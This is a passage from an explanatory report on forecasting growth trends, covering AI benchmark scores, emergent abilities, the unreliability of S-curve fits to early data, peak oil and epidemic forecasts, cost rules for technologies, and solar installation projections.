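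AI scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, rose from one end of this range to the other in eighteen months. Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, gave the score of OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 as 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). In log-odds, the score rose from −3.5 to 3.1, or about 4.4 a year, which is more than twice the rate in the table. Two scores are not enough to tell whether the rise was steady.

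Scores on the original ARC-AGI test rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, or little more than one percentage point a year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says this slow rise led many people to expect that real progress would take years. Nobody can calculate the rate in log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The score of 0% doesn't show whether GPT-3 was just below the level needed to solve its first puzzle or far below it.

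The ceiling misleads people in the opposite direction. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that a logistic curve fits scores on GPQA Diamond better than an exponential does. On this benchmark of difficult science questions, leading models climbed from about 30% to 93%. The logistic curve does fit better, but the 100% ceiling alone could produce that shape, as with the image benchmarks.

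### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities of language models, the networks behind chatbots, seemed to appear suddenly as developers made the models bigger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In the typical graph, scores stay at the level of random guessing across several model sizes and then rise sharply.

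Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a ten-character answer and gets credit only if every character is right. If its accuracy on each character is p, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect answer is p^10. As p rises in equal steps from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%, so steady improvement on each character looks like a late jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same kinds of results with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real jumps might exist.

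Later researchers looked for jumps that partial credit wouldn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams. Besides accuracy, it used two measures that change continuously, the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell below a certain level, after which they improved. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes on continuous measures, such as the length of the words a model produces, though only in small models.

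The choice of measure therefore can't explain every jump. Still, these jumps might be easier to forecast than they looked in the first graphs. If an ability appears at a particular level of loss, and loss falls smoothly, a forecaster who knew that level could estimate when the ability would appear. So far, though, researchers have identified the level only after a model has reached it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation for sudden jumps in ability. Training starts from random settings, so two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in whether they learn a skill. The probability of learning it rises smoothly with model size, but each model either learns it or doesn't. Most developers can afford to train only one model at each size, so they will see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears is partly luck. Cost also limited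 the paper's experiments, which used toy models and larger ones that the researchers had only partly reset.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The practical lesson for forecasters from Schaeffer and colleagues holds up fairly well. A flat line on an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence that there has been no progress, so it is worth looking for a finer measure before drawing that conclusion. But finer measures don't settle what counts as having an ability. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is useless to the person who asked for it, even if a finer measure gives credit for the other nine. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the question is also about whether a model has really mastered the task.

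### When an improvement becomes useful

Long tasks are similarly all-or-nothing. If one wrong step ruins a 50-step job, a system that fails at one step in ten will finish the job about once in 200 attempts. Suppose its developers halve the failure rate every year.

| Year | Failure rate per step | Completes a 10-step task | Completes a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
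| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 94% | 73% |

A company that needs the system to succeed at least half the time can give it ten-step tasks in year one and fifty-step tasks in year three. If the company has only fifty-step tasks, its managers will try the system in years zero, one and two, reject it each time, and may well stop trying. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could manage only tasks that take a person a few seconds, so they were far below that threshold for most paid work, however quickly they improved on their predecessors.

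The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that the system never corrects its mistakes. People catch and fix many of their errors, and a system that learns to do the same can complete long tasks well before its failure rate per step becomes tiny. The threshold also depends on how hard it is to check the results. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can use a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, because the program rejects the failures, but few people would ride in a driverless car that finished 99% of its trips safely.

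The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring usefulness. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how many results are at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and two other recent models scored about 21%. A client who tried the best agent in October 2025 would have rejected 39 projects out of 40. The score didn't show whether those 39 were near misses or hopeless, so it gave little warning of the rapid rise that followed.

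### Most small things stay small

A low score alone is not a promising sign. Suppose a hundred new techniques all score 1% on some test, and only two are about to improve steeply. Someone who dismisses them all will be right 98 times, while someone who has read about exponential growth bias and backs them all will be wrong 98 times, probably at some expense. People remember ARC-AGI-2 because its scores rose, and they forget the methods that scored 1% and stayed there.

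The experiments on bias don't change those odds. In nearly all of them, the experimenter gave participants an interest rate, a doubling time or a clean series of numbers, and they only had to work out where the growth led. The experiments show that people will underestimate a trend if it continues, but they give no reason to expect any particular trend to continue.

A single low score also measures only a system's level, not its rate of growth. To estimate the rate, a forecaster needs at least two measurements, taken at different times, on a scale where the system scores above the minimum. When a benchmark is too hard, easier tasks or partial credit can sometimes provide them. If the system makes no progress on the easier tasks either, that is much stronger evidence for the sceptics' view than the original low score.

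## Can early data show where growth will slow?

Forecasters can fit an S-curve to a steep trend to estimate when it will level off and at what height. The fit always gives a ceiling and a date for the inflection point, but both numbers are usually unreliable until growth has already begun to slow. The reasons are easiest to see in the equation for the logistic curve.

### The logistic equation

The logistic curve follows the equation

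y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the size of the quantity, y′ is how fast it is growing (in units per year, for example), and L is the ceiling. The constant k is the growth rate if nothing held the quantity back. The damping term, 1 − y/L, is the share of the ceiling that is still unused, so it starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as y approaches L. In an epidemic where people mix at random, this term is the chance that the next person a carrier meets has not yet caught the disease.

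Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 and k is 0.5 a year. When y is 10, the damping term is 0.99 and y grows at 49.5% a year, which is hard to distinguish from 50%. The rate is still 45% when y reaches 100, but it drops to 25% at 500 and 5% at 900. Growth in units per year is fastest at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling (500 here) on a logistic curve but can be elsewhere on other S-curves.

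While y is a tiny fraction of L, the damping term is close to 1, so the equation is approximately y′ = ky, which describes exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. The ceiling, L, does not appear in this approximation, so measurements from this period contain almost no information about it.

### Small errors, large differences

The table compares a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with an exponential, 0.51e^(0.69x). The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at x = 0, while the exponential has neither.

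| x | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 16.07 |

Between x = −4 and x = 0, the exponential and the S-curve are never more than 0.02 apart, so a forecaster whose measurements are off by 0.05 can't tell which one the data came from. By x = 2, the exponential is more than twice as high as the S-curve.

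At x = −4, the exponential is nearly twice the logistic value, so a logarithmic chart would show the difference to anyone who could measure to within a few percent of the true value, however small. Such precision is less helpful further from the ceiling. Between x = −5 and x = −2, the logistic curve rises 18-fold, from 0.7% to 12% of its ceiling, and a suitably chosen exponential stays within about 2% of it throughout.

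Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) warn in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that even small amounts of noise in early data make a logistic curve's ceiling and inflection point very uncertain. Three perfect measurements would fix the curve completely, because it has only three unknowns (the growth rate k, the ceiling L and the date of the inflection point).

A short calculation shows how little noise it takes. Suppose a quantity starts at 10, has a ceiling of 1,000 and would double every year without damping. Its first three yearly values are 10, 19.80 and 38.83, compared with 10, 20 and 40 for pure doubling. If a, b and c are the reciprocals of the three values (1/10 and so on), the ceiling follows from

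1/L = (ac − b²)/(a + c − 2b)

Now suppose that the first two measurements are perfect and the third is slightly wrong.

| Error in the third measurement | Value recorded | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% too low | 38.45 | 493 |
| None | 38.83 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% too high | 39.03 | 2,062 |
| 1% too high | 39.22 | No ceiling |

In the last row, the formula gives a negative number, which means growth appears to be speeding up. With many more measurements, independent errors would average out and the forecaster would eventually find the right ceiling, if the curve really is logistic.

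### Damping that starts late

Growth can slow in many ways, and the logistic equation describes only one. Sandberg and colleagues consider a different damping term, the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. Until y reaches half the ceiling, the term is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. The term then falls steadily, to 0.5 at three-quarters of the ceiling and 0 at the ceiling.

With this damping term, a quantity with a ceiling of 2 and one with a ceiling of 5 can follow exactly the same path until they reach 1. A forecaster couldn't tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect measurements below that level. Statisticians call the ceiling L "unidentifiable" from such data because different values produce the same observations.

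Forecasters can't always find the ceiling by waiting for the inflection point, either. Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that are identical up to that point but have different ceilings, because the damping strengthens at different speeds afterwards. If forecasters know that a curve is symmetrical, they can double its height at the inflection point to get the ceiling, but they can't determine from the early data whether it is symmetrical.

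A damping term that switches on abruptly is artificial, but real growth can behave similarly when its early and late stages depend on different things. The first buyers of a new product are often enthusiasts, and a forecaster may learn little from them about how other people will behave. An electricity shortage might not affect an industry while it is small, then suddenly limit it as it grows.

Sandberg and colleagues compare two simulated epidemics. In each, 10% of the population belongs to group A and 90% to group B. In the first epidemic, 80% of group B is immune. In the second, nobody in group B is immune, but people who catch the disease take ten days to become infectious, compared with one day in the first. Group A's immunity also differs slightly between the two. The case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days, then diverge sharply.

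Fitting a logistic curve anyway can produce what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty", because the curve has only three unknowns and the software will return an answer. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (Browning, Flegg and Murphy, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated cells growing in a dish. The simulation used the damping term 1 − (y/L)², which stays near 1 for longer than the logistic one. Ordinary logistic curves seemed to fit the data very well and gave precise estimates of k, but those estimates were wrong and depended on how many cells were in the dish at the start. A biologist comparing two dishes with different starting numbers would have concluded that identical cells grew at different rates, even though the data ran all the way to the ceiling.

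### What forecasters can learn at each stage

Early data mostly give information about an S-curve's growth rate (k), and late data about its ceiling (L). Sandberg and colleagues cite calculations by Aidan Daly and others, who measured how much the curve's values change when k or L changes slightly. Early on, a small change in k affects the values strongly, while a small change in L hardly affects them. This reverses after the inflection point, because a quantity that has nearly stopped growing is close to L whatever its original growth rate.

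The ceiling and the date of the slowdown are also hard to separate using early data. If L is the ceiling and T is the date of the inflection point, the early part of a logistic curve is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − T)). Doubling L and moving T one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the ceiling by a factor of 1,000, place the inflection point about ten doubling times too late, and still fit the early data. For a quantity that doubles every six months, the estimated date would be about five years too late.

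Several people have tested this by generating data from a known process and fitting S-curves to the early part. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and made a new logistic forecast at each stage. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection point arrived at around day 20. At almost every stage, therefore, the forecast was that growth was about to slow.

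They say a similar pattern appears in ceilings because early estimates tend towards twice the current level. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so these estimates place it at the present. Another likely cause is that a distant ceiling barely changes the curve's shape, so only a nearby ceiling can help the curve fit a chance dip in the latest measurements.

In April 2020, Constance Crozier published an animation that added random errors to points along an S-curve and showed how the best fit changed as more points came in. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase. It was still wrong in the steep middle of the curve, with more than 40 points, and became correct only when the data started to level off. Real data would be harder to fit, because these points came from the same type of curve that Crozier was fitting.

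In December 2025, Cook reported a similar test in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. The true curve had a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0, and the measurements had a typical error of 0.05. Cook planned to fit 1,000 sets of 16 points.

| Data available | Height of the true curve at the end | Estimated ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| Time −5 to −2 | 12% of the ceiling | Software found no best fit |
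| Time −5 to 0 | 50% | Software found no best fit |
| Time −5 to 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| Time −5 to 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even at time 2, when only 12% of the growth remained, some fits put the ceiling below the level the true curve had already reached, while others put it 70% too high. More points narrowed the range of estimates in the last two rows but didn't help the software find a best fit in the first two.

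Cook's test somewhat understates what early data can show, because an error of 0.05 is several times larger than the true value at time −5. But a reader then tried 10,000 points from the same early period with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with rough prior assumptions about each unknown. The estimated growth rate was between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1), while the ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained highly uncertain.

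### Peak oil and the coronavirus

Oil production is a good test of S-curve forecasting because the amount of oil in the ground is finite, so the total ever extracted must level off. Annual production peaks at the inflection point of that total. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and world production by about 2000.

American production did peak in 1970, which made Hubbert famous. His forecast relied on geologists' figures for total recoverable oil as well as on curve fitting. Their most likely figure, 150 billion barrels, put the peak in 1965. A total of 200 billion, which Hubbert thought optimistic, put it in 1970. A third more oil delayed the predicted peak by only five years, so the date could be roughly right even though the total was very uncertain.

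Hubbert's prediction for the world failed. He expected oil production to peak at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but it passed that level in 1967 and was more than twice as high by 2012. Later forecasters also kept predicting that a peak was near. In 2001 the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes used Hubbert's method to predict one around 2005, and wrote that nothing plausible could delay it until 2009. Colin Campbell, who helped to popularise the term "peak oil", predicted a peak in 1989, then in 2004, then in 2010. Sandberg and colleagues plot many such forecasts, not all of them based on S-curves, and note that they have failed fairly consistently.

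Even Hubbert's success with the American forecast was temporary, because new drilling methods made it possible to extract oil he had not counted. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports that US crude production reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, compared with about 10 million in 1970. The International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026) shows that world oil supply set a record in September 2025.

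A forecaster who fitted a curve in late 2026 might again find a peak in the recent past, because war in the Gulf reduced oil supply that year. But the IEA expects supply to rise in 2027 by more than it fell, the Emirati news agency WAM reports in *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026).

Forecasts of the coronavirus pandemic failed similarly, but much faster. S-curves fitted the Chinese outbreaks well in hindsight. In July 2020, Peipei Wang and three colleagues then used a logistic model to predict that the pandemic would peak in late October, with 14.12 million total infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote about this forecast in 2021, the real total was already at least ten times higher. They attribute part of forecasters' general optimism to government failures and to second and third waves, which no single S-curve could have captured.

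A more cautious method would at least have shown the uncertainty. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted an epidemic model that included lockdown to Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the data well, but its possible futures ranged from a flattening curve to further exponential growth, and only 26% of them included a peak caused by the lockdown. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, after the data ended. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the possible futures still differed widely.

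Forecasts improve quickly once the inflection point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak and could detect its three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. For the second wave, the estimated total was 223 cases one day after the turning point, rose to 271 four days later, and settled near 249 within two weeks. These estimates are accurate enough to be useful to a hospital, but they come too late to warn of the peak.

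Some forecasts have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly predicted the outbreak's turning point on 13 April. That was three days ahead, during a strict lockdown that made a slowdown likely anyway.

### What outside knowledge can add

All these difficulties apply to forecasters who rely only on the curve. *Think before you fit* (2025), a tutorial on models in biology, recommends three remedies: measuring another quantity as well, improving the model's structure, and adding prior knowledge.

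Knowing the ceiling helps most. If refrigerator ownership is rising exponentially from 1% of households, a forecaster can work out roughly when growth must slow, because ownership cannot pass 100%. The early data already give the growth rate, and a known ceiling rules out curves that fit those data equally well but level off higher and later, or lower and sooner. Even a rough ceiling can give a useful date, as it did in Hubbert's forecast of US oil production. The forecaster must still assume a shape for the curve, since growth may start to slow well before the ceiling or only near it.

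Estimates of the ceiling have to come from independent evidence. One early paper on covid-19 suggested that logistic forecasts become reliable once the count passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paper's estimates of the ceiling were far too low, so anyone who applied the rule using them would have trusted the forecasts too early.

Forecasters who know the mechanism can also use it to estimate the turning point, when growth starts to slow, instead of the final height. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examined the 2015 and 2016 outbreaks in Brazil of Zika, a disease spread by mosquitoes. Estimates of the final total based on case counts alone did not stabilize until shortly after the turning point. But mosquito numbers in Brazil fall sharply from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. When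 the paper assumed a turning point in February, March or April 2016, the estimates stabilized as more data came in, and they were more accurate when the assumed date was closer to the real one.

Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve. In each of 500 trials, they took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages are weaker evidence that knowing the rate helps than they seem, because the method assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is exactly 1, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been correct. The individual estimates were also more scattered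 when the growth rate was known.

This shows how much of a forecast can come from its assumptions when the data are weak, though it isn't an argument against using prior knowledge. A forecaster who had allowed ceilings of up to 1,000 would have started with a very different average.

Theodore Modis defends the use of S-curves in *Forecasting* (2020), a review by 80 researchers and practitioners. He thinks the uncertainty can be measured. He and Alain Debecker fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and produced tables that show how uncertain each parameter is, depending on the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data cover. These tables are useful when growth is known to be logistic, but they don't cover growth that is damped in some other way.

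Modis also accepts that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low. He suggests trying several fits that weight the data points differently, and preferring the one with the highest ceiling if there is good reason to. Sandberg and colleagues similarly suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, unless there is reason to think damping starts early.

### How much a good fit is worth

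A good fit is evidence for a curve only to the extent that other curves fit worse. Suppose a forecaster thinks a trend is equally likely to level off soon or to continue for another decade. If an S-curve and an exponential fit the data equally well, the chances should stay at 50% each. If the data are 20% more probable under the S-curve than under the exponential, the chance of levelling off rises only to about 55%.

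A good S-curve fit is weak evidence that growth is about to slow, including the fit that researchers at Wharton have made to AI data. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve always fits at least as well as the best exponential, and random errors will often make it fit slightly better. Likewise, a straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence that growth will continue, because an S-curve can look the same while far below its ceiling.

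Even a real slowdown may not mean that a ceiling is near. In the model that Castro and colleagues used, weak and strong lockdowns bend the curve of cases in much the same way at first. Cases then start to fall under a strong lockdown, but under a weak one they grow exponentially again at a lower rate. A technology might likewise go from doubling every six months to doubling every year and continue at that pace for decades.

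Forecasters can at least check whether an estimated inflection point is an artefact of the method. They can remove the last few years of data, fit the curve again, and see whether it predicts the years they removed. If the inflection point moves back by that same number of years, the method probably just places it near the end of whatever data is used.

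## How accurate have simple trend lines been for other technologies?

Forecasters can test a method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed. Any method can be lucky once, so researchers have run thousands of hindcasts on technologies from transistors to beer. Most of this work looks at cost per unit, because it is one of the few measures that such different products share.

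### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

Under Moore's rule, a generalised form of the trend in computer chips, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's rule, it falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed his rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. He attributed part of the saving to workers gaining experience and getting better tools.

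Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 10 to 39 years of data on each. Goddard's rule, one of the four, predicts cost from the current year's production, on the theory that larger factories make each unit more cheaply. For each year in each record, the team fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

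Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's did worse over short periods. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. Its extra adjustable number had made it fit random variation in the data, which statisticians call overfitting. The choice among the remaining rules mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another.

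Moore's and Wright's rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10% a year. Cost then falls by 27% each time production doubles, so Moore's rule, which tracks cost over time, and Wright's rule, which tracks it against cumulative production, describe the same history. Nagy and colleagues found that this relationship held closely across their data.

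Wright's narrow lead is less useful in practice because the rule requires knowing how much the industry will produce. The hindcasts used the true figure, but a real forecaster would have to predict it first. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's rule, and the two rules usually missed in the same direction.

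The two rules would give different forecasts if production growth suddenly changed. Costs would then fall faster or more slowly under Wright's rule but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's. The 62 records contained too few such cases to show which rule is right.

### What a short record costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of Moore's rule should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

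y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y(t), and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility.

In this model, shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials raises the cost by 20% one year, the model's forecasts for all later years also rise by 20%. Forecasters who instead fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs assume that costs will return to the line.

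The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then projects it τ years ahead from the latest cost. This forecast can go wrong in two ways.

1. New shocks will occur. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they come to K²τ.
2. The estimated drift is slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.

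The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m)

In Farmer and Lafond's data, hard disks and laser diodes have a volatility K close to 0.3. At K = 0.3, a ten-year forecast based on five years of data has a variance of 0.09 × (10 + 20) = 2.7. The standard deviation is the square root, 1.64, and since these are logarithms, that means a factor of e^1.64, or about 5. With thirty years of data, the variance is 0.09 × (10 + 3.3) = 1.2 and the factor is about 3. If the forecast is $10, the actual cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling between $2 and $52 with five years of data, and between $3.30 and $30 with thirty.

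The table gives the factor for other periods, with K still at 0.3.

| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 30 years of data | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

A short record hardly affects a forecast two years ahead, but it makes a twenty-year forecast almost useless because the error in the estimated drift builds up every year.

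Even these factors are too small for a young technology, because they are calculated as if the forecaster knew K. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). It doubles with five years of data and rises by 7% with thirty. For forecasts ten years ahead, the factor of 5 becomes about 10, while the factor of 3 barely changes.

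Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies. Each forecast used only five yearly changes and looked up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, and the revised formula matched the errors well. They chose the size of the term to fit those same errors, which weakens the test, although a single value worked for almost all of the twenty forecast horizons.

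The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there was much less data to test this. Accuracy kept improving as the window of past data lengthened to sixteen years, the longest reported in detail, so a technology's older data still helped predict its future. Some trends broke, but too rarely or too mildly to spoil the overall results.

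Steep trends were harder to forecast than gentle ones. Volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so a technology that improved five times as fast typically had about four times the volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. A forecaster with a steep, young trend therefore has to work with high volatility (a large K) as well as few data points (a small m).

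### Trend lines against experts and energy models

Trend-line forecasts with wide error ranges may still be off by less than the alternatives, which for energy have been expert opinion and large economic models. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used a version of Wright's rule with error ranges like Farmer and Lafond's. Earlier researchers had checked the method with roughly 6,000 hindcasts on 50 technologies. Way and colleagues applied it to past data on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. For the first three, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the cost record was short and volatile. These hindcasts also used the true figures for later production, which forecasters would have had to estimate at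 the time.

Nine modelling teams whose models inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, systems became about 80% cheaper, compared with 23% in the average projection.

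Many of these models included Wright's rule, but their builders also added limits on how quickly the world could install solar panels, and "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. A floor cost plays the same role as the ceiling of an S-curve, and modellers had little evidence for where to put it. Real costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels, whose inflation-adjusted prices are about the same as they were 140 years ago.

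*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks two sets of cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One set came from surveys of experts, and the other from versions of Moore's and Wright's rules, with forecasts made from the same period. The rules' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the rules' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges tended to be too narrow, a fault that *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports from reviews of past technology forecasts.

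Both the rules and the experts underestimated progress in five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closer to one test than to six, because the same policies lowered several of the costs at once. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, no forecast covered more than ten years, and the team warned against concluding that rules generally beat experts.

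Batteries are a more extreme example. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that together put the price of a truck battery at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

### Forecasts of solar installations

The best-known forecasts of this kind are about how much solar capacity the world will install each year, for which the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios in its annual outlook. Auke Hoekstra, an adviser at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted successive outlooks against the real figures. Actual installations climb steeply, while one outlook after another starts near the latest figure and stays almost flat. Annual installations rose from under 20 gigawatts (GW) in 2010 to 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017. Yet pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018)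 reports that the 2018 outlook showed annual installations falling to 90 GW before growth resumed.

The IEA explained its reasoning soon afterwards in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* If installations kept growing by 27% a year, the world would install more than 2,100 GW in 2030, over six times the capacity of all the power plants it built in 2015. The targets of the five leading markets (the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India) required only about 70 GW a year. As solar power spreads, the electricity it produces at midday also becomes less valuable. The IEA pointed to the precedent of onshore wind, where installations fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though costs were still falling.

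These arguments were sensible, but the simple trend line did far better for eight years. The middle column below continues the 27% growth rate from 2017.

| Year | At 27% a year from 2017 | Actual, or forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 GW | 97 GW |
| 2025 | 656 GW | 605–664 GW |
| 2026 | 834 GW | 547–556 GW (forecast) |
| 2030 | 2,170 GW | 632–658 GW (forecast) |

Figures for the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025 range from 605 GW to 664 GW. The lower figure is an early IEA count reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and the higher one is from the industry association SolarPower Europe, reported in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

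Defenders of such outlooks usually say that they contain scenarios rather than predictions, and that scenarios only work out the consequences of certain policies. Way and colleagues note that modellers say "projection" instead of "forecast" for this reason. The defence has some merit, because a scenario based on existing targets can't include targets that nobody has set yet. China's solar target for 2020, for example, rose from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW by the end of 2016.

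Even the IEA's scenario with much stronger action on climate change and air pollution had the five leading solar markets together installing only about 120 GW a year by 2030. China alone installed 382 GW in 2025. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* also finds a contradiction in the scenarios that kept policies unchanged. If policy caused the past growth, the same policies should keep installations growing, but the scenarios had growth stop at once. Two decades of installing about 100 GW a year would also make panels much cheaper, which should attract more buyers. Scenarios that err in the same direction year after year are a poor guide for planning, whether or not the IEA calls them forecasts.

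The trend line for solar power failed in 2026. The IEA now expects 547 GW of new capacity for the year, 14% less than its latest count of 634 GW for 2025, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). By the agency's count, this would be the first fall in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. The main cause is China, which now makes solar producers sell their electricity on the open market, where they get far lower prices than before. Several large markets are also near saturation, and operators have to switch panels off for more hours to protect the grid. The IEA described a similar problem of falling value in 2019 and was right that it could slow solar power down, but the slowdown came years later than it expected.

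The slowdown was partly visible beforehand. SolarPower Europe's figures show installations growing by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Even so, professional forecasters were too optimistic this time. In early 2025, BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026. It had cut this forecast to 649 GW by December 2025 and to 584 GW by October 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). It cut the forecast again in November.

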